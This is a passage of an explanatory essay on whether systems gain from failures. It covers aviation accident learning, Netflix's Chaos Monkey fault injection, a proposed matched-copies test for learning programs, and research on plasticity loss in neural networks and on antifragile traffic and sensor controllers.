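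### Does every plane crash make flying safer?

Airlines have had to learn from near misses as well. In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly cleared the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

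The US government responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others can report mistakes in confidence, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty for it. Similarly, the only purpose of an accident investigation under international rules is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame. Investigators recover the flight recorders, reconstruct what happened and publish recommendations for everyone who flies that type of aircraft.

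Few workplaces treat failure this way. Bennett and Snyder quote the management scholar Amy Edmondson, who asked executives how many of their organisation's failures deserve blame. They usually said 2 to 5 percent, but said that 70 to 90 percent are treated as if they do. This gives employees good reason to hide their failures. In a study with Anita Tucker, Edmondson also found that hospitals were not learning from the problems their nurses faced each day. Eskreis-Winkler found in *The Failure Gap* (2026) that people beyond the workplace also report failures less often than successes, and are therefore unaware of many problems around them.

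The way aviation investigates failures addresses most of the obstacles that the experiments with people suggest. Investigators study someone else's failure, so their self-esteem isn't at stake. They also provide the kind of corrective explanation that helped participants in the symbol tests, and pass it on to pilots who have never made the mistake.

Flying has become much safer over the same period. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, estimated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977. Between 2018 and 2022 it was one for every 13.7 million, a risk about 39 times lower. This fits Taleb's claim that every plane crash makes flying safer, but doesn't prove it, because engines became more reliable and simulators and navigation improved, and some of that would have happened without any crashes. The evidence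 on individual airlines doesn't settle the question either. Bennett and Snyder found that a well-known study of whether airlines learn from accidents uses a model similar to the one that produces apparent learning from random data.

Individual accidents are better evidence, because one can trace what changed afterwards. The TWA crash led to the reporting system, and investigators can often identify a part or procedure that airlines replaced because of a particular accident. But the claim does not hold for every crash. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after faulty sensor data caused an automatic system to push its nose down repeatedly, and 189 people died. US regulators sent pilots a warning and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction. They estimated that, without a correction, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.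 In March 2019 the same system contributed to a second crash, in Ethiopia, which killed 157 people.

So the industry had identified the danger before the second crash and still didn't prevent it. A crash makes flying safer only if investigators find the cause and airlines or manufacturers act on it in time. After the second crash, authorities around the world grounded the aircraft, and US regulators kept it grounded for 20 months while Boeing changed the system. Future passengers benefited from the changes, but the two crashes had killed 346 people.

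Taleb's claim also implies that, if crashes are the main source of safety, progress should stall as flying becomes safer, because there are fewer crashes to learn from. Reports of near misses avoid this problem because they provide lessons even in a year without an accident.

### Breaking software on purpose

Software companies can go further and cause the failures themselves. Netflix began doing this after moving its video service to servers rented from Amazon. Any of these servers could stop at any moment, and Netflix didn't want viewers to notice. Its engineers wrote a program called Chaos Monkey, which switches off servers at random while customers are using them.

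The program runs during working hours, when engineers are at their desks. Suppose it switches off a server that recommends films. If the service is well designed, other servers take over. If it isn't, some viewers see an error, and an engineer finds out why the other servers didn't take over during the day instead of in the middle of the night. She then changes the design so that losing another server does no harm.

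This practice, known as fault injection, proved useful in September 2014, when Amazon had to restart many of its machines at short notice. The restart affected 218 of the more than 2,700 servers Netflix used for one of its main databases, and 22 of the 218 didn't come back. Netflix reported that customers noticed nothing, and credited the experience it had gained by running Chaos Monkey on the database.

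This is only one event, and nobody knows how Netflix would have fared without the practice. Surviving small faults can also give people the same kind of confidence as near misses. On Christmas Eve 2012, after Netflix had been using Chaos Monkey for more than a year, a fault at Amazon disabled the system that distributes traffic among servers in an entire region. Many viewers couldn't watch anything for hours. Losing single servers had taught Netflix little about losing a region, and it later began to rehearse regional failures as well.

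In *Principles of Antifragile Software* (2014), software researcher Martin Monperrus applies to software Taleb's statement that antifragile systems love errors. Most traditional methods for making software dependable don't fit this description, because they aim to prevent errors or survive them. Monperrus argues that injecting faults into software in use can fit it, if the improvement is worth the losses the faults cause.

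For example, suppose a company's hidden weaknesses cause 300 minutes of lost service a year. It starts to inject faults, which cause another 2 minutes a week, or 104 minutes a year. If its engineers fix what they find and the unplanned losses fall to 100 minutes, the total is 204 minutes, less than before. If they fix only a little and unplanned losses fall to 250, the total is 354, and the company would have lost less service without injecting faults. If they are too busy to read the reports, unplanned losses stay at 300 and the total is 404.

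The faults are the same in all three cases, so the difference lies in the engineers. Chaos Monkey itself does not learn, and neither does a service that replaces a failed server by a fixed rule. Such a service may be robust or resilient, but it improves only when someone changes it. As with AI programs that engineers retrain, the learning system is usually the software together with its engineers. It may therefore stop being antifragile when they move to another project, even if the code stays the same.

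Monperrus also describes an exception, software that repairs its own bugs while running. If a program changes its own code after an error and avoids that error from then on, it has learned without an engineer. But it then faces the same difficulties an engineer would in recognising the failure, finding the right cause and checking that the repair doesn't break something else. People did not always recognise failures, even when they had photographs of foam falling from the space shuttle.

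## How can one tell which class a system belongs to?

Engineers can copy a learning program, expose one copy to an adverse event and see which copy does better. The unexposed copy shows how the learner would have done without the event, which is the comparison the counterfactual definition requires. Nobody can do the same for Netflix, because its history can't be rerun without Chaos Monkey.

### A test with matched copies

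Take an invented example. A post office has a program that reads handwritten addresses. Clerks correct its mistakes, and every night it retrains on the envelopes they have corrected. Then a dirty scanner starts to blur some of the images. To find out what blur does to the program, the engineers could proceed in this order:

1. Fix the system, the event, the measure and the period. Here the system is the program with its nightly retraining, and the event is a week in which the scanner blurs one envelope in five. The measure is the percentage of addresses that the program reads correctly, and the period ends four weeks later. Engineers who choose these after seeing the results can usually find a choice that flatters the program.
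2. Copy the program. The exposed copy gets the blurred week, and the control run gets the same envelopes without blur. Further pairs of copies get weaker or stronger blur, because a small dose may help where a large one harms.
3. Let both copies learn with equal resources, meaning the same number of corrected envelopes and the same computing time.
4. Test both on ordinary envelopes, on blurred ones, and on a kind of damage that neither has met, such as water stains. Use throwaway copies for this, since a learner may learn from the test itself.
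5. Repeat everything with other envelopes and other random settings, and report how much the results vary.

The third step is easy to get wrong because a blurred week produces more mistakes. The clerks will probably correct more envelopes, and the program may improve only because it got more corrections. A third copy that gets the extra corrections but no blur would separate the effect of the corrections from that of the blur. Resources matter for other comparisons too. When Hajimiri and colleagues gave AI agents similar budgets, the ones with a memory did worse than the plain one.

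Researchers cannot copy a student or a hospital, but they can assign many of them at random to two groups, which makes the groups alike on average. Where random assignment is impossible, they can look for a cut-off like the one that separated applicants who narrowly won a research grant from those who narrowly missed one.

### Two invented results

Before the blurred week, both copies read 70 percent of addresses correctly. Four weeks after it, the exposed copy read 74 percent correctly and the control copy read 76 percent. The program is therefore fragile to the blur, which left the exposed copy two points below the control. Comparing the exposed copy only with its own earlier score would make the program look antifragile, because that score rose by four points.

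Other doses give other answers:

| Envelopes blurred | Exposed copy, before | Exposed copy, after | Control run, after | Effect of the blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70 | 77 | 76 | +1 |
| 20% | 70 | 74 | 76 | −2 |
| 60% | 70 | 65 | 76 | −11 |

These figures would need many repetitions to be reliable. Suppose the engineers run 30 pairs of copies at the middle dose and the exposed copy is 2 points behind on average, with a standard deviation of 6 points across pairs. The average is uncertain by about 2.1 points either way, so the blur may have done nothing. With 100 pairs, the uncertainty falls to about 1.2 points, which is small enough to show that the blur did harm.

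"Robust" is the hardest classification to support, because a small study that finds no difference may have missed one. The engineers should say beforehand how small a difference they will ignore. If they choose one point, they will need about 140 pairs to show that the effect is smaller than that, even if the true effect is zero.

Now suppose that a second program goes through the same test, with these scores at the end:

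| Test | Exposed copy | Control run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary envelopes | 73 | 76 | −3 |
| Blurred envelopes | 68 | 55 | +13 |
| Water-stained envelopes | 52 | 54 | −2 |

This program would be classed as antifragile if tested only on blurred envelopes, but as fragile if tested only on ordinary ones. The exposed copy reads more addresses overall only if blurred envelopes make up more than about 19 percent of the post, so whether it is more useful to the post office depends on how often the scanner gets dirty. It seems to have learned about blur in particular rather than damaged images in general, since it does slightly worse on water stains.

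### Networks that gradually stop learning

A neural network trained on a long series of tasks often becomes worse at learning new ones. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting, which lowers performance on old tasks. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports it in several kinds of network, with experiments that include many of the steps above.

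In one experiment, a network learned to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses, then moved on to another pair. The tasks don't get harder over time, so a falling score means the network is learning less well. It got up to 88 percent right on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it was at best slightly better than a linear network, a far simpler design.

In a second experiment, one network learned 5 classes of picture, then 10, then 15, until it had learned all 100. At each stage the researchers compared it with a control, a new network trained from scratch on the same classes. The older network did better at first, but it lost ground after 40 classes and finished 5 percent behind. By then it had made 4,000 passes through the available pictures, and the new one only 200. The final result is more striking because the extra training should have helped, but that training may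 by itself explain the early advantage.

The third experiment shows best why a control matters. A simulated ant-like robot had to walk forwards, and the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. With a standard learning method, the robot walked well until the first change and then got worse and worse. It would be natural to conclude that the changes had harmed it. But the researchers also ran the method on a floor that never changed. Performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed at every attempt. Prolonged training was therefore enough to ruin the learner, with or without changes in the floor. (Even this control was not quite free of change, because a robot that walks differently also has different experiences to learn from.)

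Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested whether language models also become slower to learn as training goes on. They trained models on eight languages in turn, 5 billion tokens at a time. After each round of eight, they copied the model, trained the copy on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded it. The models had between 5 million and 314 million parameters, not counting those that store the vocabulary. All of them eventually learned Vietnamese more slowly, but the slowdown generally began later in larger models. The 12-million-parameter model slowed down after the first round, and the 83-million-parameter model only after the seventh.

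The fitted formula puts the start of the decline at 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269 tasks, where P is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large therefore starts to decline after about 6.7 times as many tasks. For a model with a billion parameters, about three times the size of the largest one tested, the formula extrapolates to 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens.

They also trained the three smallest models on a steady mixture of the eight languages, as a control without abrupt changes. These models lost plasticity too. The 27-million-parameter model fell below its starting level after 475 billion tokens of the mixture, and after 320 billion when the languages came in turn. This suggests that the abrupt changes sped up the decline, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the starting level was measured after 5 billion tokens in one case and 40 billion in the other.

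The best study of a range of doses is Liu and Mou's *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026). They trained a network to memorise random labels for pictures of digits, with new labels for each task. When the labels changed all at once, accuracy fell from 100 percent to the level of guessing within 50 tasks. They then blended the old labels into the new ones over 2, 10, 20 or 50 steps. The smaller the steps, the less accuracy the network lost, and with 50 steps accuracy stayed close to 100 percent.

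This fits Taleb's preference for small shocks, but it shows only that gentle change does less harm. Liu and Mou had no copy whose task never changed, so they couldn't tell whether gentle change helps. Slow change can also do harm. In another of Dohare and colleagues' experiments, the inputs changed one bit at a time, and the network's error still rose in the long run. That network had only five hidden units, so the result may not apply to larger ones.

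### Keeping the ability to learn

Dohare and colleagues propose a remedy called continual backpropagation, which replaces a few of the network's units during training. The program keeps a running score for each unit, based on how active the unit is and how strongly it affects the next layer. From time to time, it gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming connections and sets its outgoing connections to zero, so that the new unit doesn't disturb what the network has learned. A new unit can't be replaced until it has had time to become useful. In the experiment with 100 classes, the program replaced about one unit in a 512-unit layer every 200 updates, and the network did not lose plasticity.

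Other methods restrain the parameters or restart units by different rules. The table combines results from Dohare and colleagues, Liu and Mou, and *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026), which used the walking robot again:

| Method | What it does | Where it worked | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 regularisation | Pulls all parameters towards zero | Pairs of pictures, for 5,000 tasks | Random labels in a simple network; artificial language tasks |
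| Shrink and Perturb | Shrinks parameters and adds small random changes | Pairs of pictures; artificial language tasks | Only partly helped with 100 classes; erratic with random labels |
| Continual backpropagation | Replaces the least useful units | Pairs of pictures; 100 classes; walking robot | Very sensitive to its settings on the robot unless combined with L2 |
| ReDo | Restarts inactive units | Some help with random labels | Artificial language tasks; declined late in training on the robot |

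The method in *Calibrated Partial Resets* returned the robot to its best performance after each change of floor, even after 400 million steps. The method in *SingularClip* (2026) lost very little plasticity over 30 runs and did better than six other methods. The newer methods are hard to rank because, as *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) points out, there is no standard set of tests and researchers keep introducing new ones.

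Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that none of the signs they examined inside the network, such as inactive units or growing parameters, reliably tracks the loss of plasticity. Looking for these signs is therefore not a reliable substitute for such tests. In their 53-million-parameter model, more than 95 percent of the units in one layer became nearly inactive. The 12-million-parameter model lost more plasticity, yet its share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth round while its learning kept getting worse.

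A method can also pass one half of the fourth step and fail the other. *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (2026) tested networks separately on old and new tasks, after letting them adapt briefly to each. EWC, a method that stabilises a network by limiting changes to its parameters, kept performance steady on old tasks, but performance on new tasks got much worse as the series went on. EWC had looked fine on a series of only five tasks, so a short test would have missed this decline.

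By the definitions used here, a network that keeps learning equally well through thousands of changes is robust. Such a network is a counterexample, at least in the laboratory, to Jin and Lee's doubt that systems stay robust for long. With L2 regularisation, Dohare and colleagues' network kept improving over 5,000 pairs of pictures. It could be antifragile, if the changes themselves caused the improvement, or it could just have benefited from more practice. Comparing it with a copy that had as much training but fewer changes of task would help to tell which.

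### A growing lead over rivals

In *Antifragile perimeter control*, Sun, Makridis and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to manage traffic at the edge of a simulated city centre. Every three minutes, a controller sets the share of traffic that may cross the boundary. If too many cars get in, traffic slows and can stop completely. The new controller's inputs include how fast the number of cars is changing and whether that change is speeding up. It also earns extra reward for leaving spare room in the centre.

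The controller trained on 50 simulated rush hours with normal traffic. In the next 25, the disruption grew each time. In one version up to 12,000 extra cars appeared, about a third of normal demand, and in another the centre lost up to 30 percent of its road capacity. The controller faced each new level before it could train on it. Sun and colleagues ran every scenario 25 times and compared the total time that vehicles spent on the roads with the result of an earlier learning controller:

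| Disruption | Average time saved | Time saved at the peak | Skewness, new controller | Skewness, earlier controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cars, steady increase | 10.7% | 27.6% | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Extra cars, irregular increase | 11.9% | 22.6% | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Less road capacity, steady loss | 18.5% | 41.9% | 0.54 | about 1 |
| Less road capacity, irregular loss | 15.3% | 28.1% | 0.73 | 0.75 |

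The new controller's lead over the earlier one grows with the disruption, but its own performance still gets worse, as vehicles spend more time on the roads under both controllers. Suppose the earlier controller's total rises from 100 to 200 hours and the new one's from 95 to 145. The time saved grows from 5 to 27.5 percent, even though traffic under the new controller has become much slower. The earlier controller loses more because it follows demand closely. Once the peak has passed, it lets cars in again while the centre is still too full, whereas the new one holds them back for longer.

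Sun and colleagues measure antifragility by skewness, which describes whether a set of results has a longer tail on the high or the low side. Less time on the roads is better, so a positive value means fragile and a negative one antifragile. All the values in the table are positive, so they claim only that their controller is "relatively more antifragile" than its rivals, which is a weaker claim than the paper's subtitle, "Thriving on disruptions". They think that full antifragility may be unattainable on city roads.

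Even a negative skewness would not show that a system gains from disruption. If three growing disruptions cause losses of 10, 25 and 30 hours, the skewness is negative, although each loss is larger than the last. The measure can also make a severe failure look better than it is. Once the roads are completely blocked, further disruption adds little to the loss, so the earlier controller's skewness levelled off when its traffic had stopped moving.

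This study carried out three of the test's steps: it used several doses of disruption, repeated the runs and let the controllers keep learning. However, it compared different controllers under the same disruption, while the test would compare copies of one controller with and without the disruption. The disruption also grew as the controller gained experience, so their effects are hard to separate. The missing experiment would be easy to run in a simulation. One copy could spend the last 25 rush hours in normal traffic while the other faced the disruption. Both could then face normal traffic, a surge of cars and something new to both, such as a closed bridge.

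One hint that learning matters is that vehicles spent more than twice as long on the roads at the peak of the extra traffic when learning rates were a quarter as high. But a slower learner may also have been worse prepared before the disruptions began.

### Software that retrains when conditions change

Self-adaptive software adjusts its own settings while it runs. Scotti, Perez-Palacin and colleagues tested such software in *Antifragility via Online Learning and Monitoring*, using a simulated network of 14 wireless sensors that pass messages to a gateway. A managing program adjusts the links between sensors to save energy. In one scenario, an extra sensor floods the network with messages, disappears, and later returns in a slightly different place. In the other, a central sensor fails and then returns.

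Three managers used reinforcement learning. The static one trained once at the start, and the passive one retrained every four hours. The active one compared the network with a simulated twin and retrained only when it detected a change. If the new situation closely resembled an earlier one, it reused the settings it had learned then. If the resemblance was weaker, it used those settings as a starting point, and otherwise it began from scratch.

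This design could prevent the second post office program's problem. A manager that stores separate settings for ordinary and disturbed conditions can learn about a disturbance without getting worse at its ordinary work. But it has to recognise which conditions it is in, and two of the changes showed up only in measurements other than energy use.

Which manager was best depended on the measure. On average, the active manager used less energy than the other two and spent less time training than the passive one. A manager designed by human experts used less energy than all three and shared the load more fairly, but it lost more messages.

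Scotti and colleagues regard the active and passive managers as antifragile and the static one as merely resilient. But all the managers met the same events, so the comparison with the static manager measures the value of learning, not the value of the events. To find out whether the first flood of messages improved the active manager, one would need to compare how it handles the second flood with how a copy that missed the first one does. This would be easy to do in the simulated network.

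### Warning signs

Jin and Lee list four "red flags" that a system claimed to be robust may be fragile. The first is a developer's assurance that the system has passed *the* robustness test. The test with matched copies could expose this overconfidence because it uses several doses and an unfamiliar event, but it could just as easily become the next single test that developers boast of passing. A pass also becomes outdated if the system keeps learning, because the system in use is no longer the one the engineers tested.

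The second sign, and the easiest to detect, is a plan that doesn't mention updates over time. If nothing in a system changes after an event, as with the language-model designs in CAFE, the exposed copy will score the same as the control run afterwards, apart from chance, so the system can be robust at best.

The third is the assumption that attackers never adapt. The test would miss this if the engineers prepared all the attacks in advance. To catch it, they would have to let attackers study the exposed copy after it has learned and then attack again, and let outsiders try attacks the engineers had not thought of.

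Where the engineers draw the system's boundary determines whether the test detects the fourth sign, a lack of feedback once the system is in use. In the laboratory, they may pass every failure back to the program. If nobody does this at the post office, the program will do well in the test but learn nothing in use.

These signs are more useful for exposing weak claims than for identifying fragile systems. A pocket calculator, for example, gets no updates and sends no feedback, yet it adds correctly for years. Jin and Lee accept that ordinary robustness may be enough where conditions are stable and predictable.

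### Events that nobody can try

Some events are too rare for a company to test a system by waiting for them. Suppose a failure strikes a system once in 50 years on average. A company that watches ten such systems for five years still has a 37 percent chance of never seeing it. If the company sees the failure once, it has a single case with no control run, and it can't estimate how much the result would vary.

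Some disruptions are too destructive to cause on purpose. *Preparing for Black Swans* recommends simulations and small-scale trials where mistakes would be irreversible. Jin and Lee add that statistical methods can estimate how uncertain the results are when data are scarce. These suggestions are sensible, but small trials can mislead. In the post office example, blurring 5 percent of the envelopes helped the program slightly, but blurring 60 percent did serious harm, which nobody could have predicted from the first result. Sun and colleagues likewise warn that their controller is unsuitable for catastrophes that quickly block the roads, however well it copes with lesser disruptions.

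A simulation can include larger shocks, but only kinds its makers have thought of, and the simulated system will respond only in ways they have programmed. The fourth step of the test has the same limit, because the engineers already knew about the water stains that were new to the program. Engineers can't prepare even the first step for an event that nobody has imagined, and a system that has gained from every shock so far may still be fragile to such an event.
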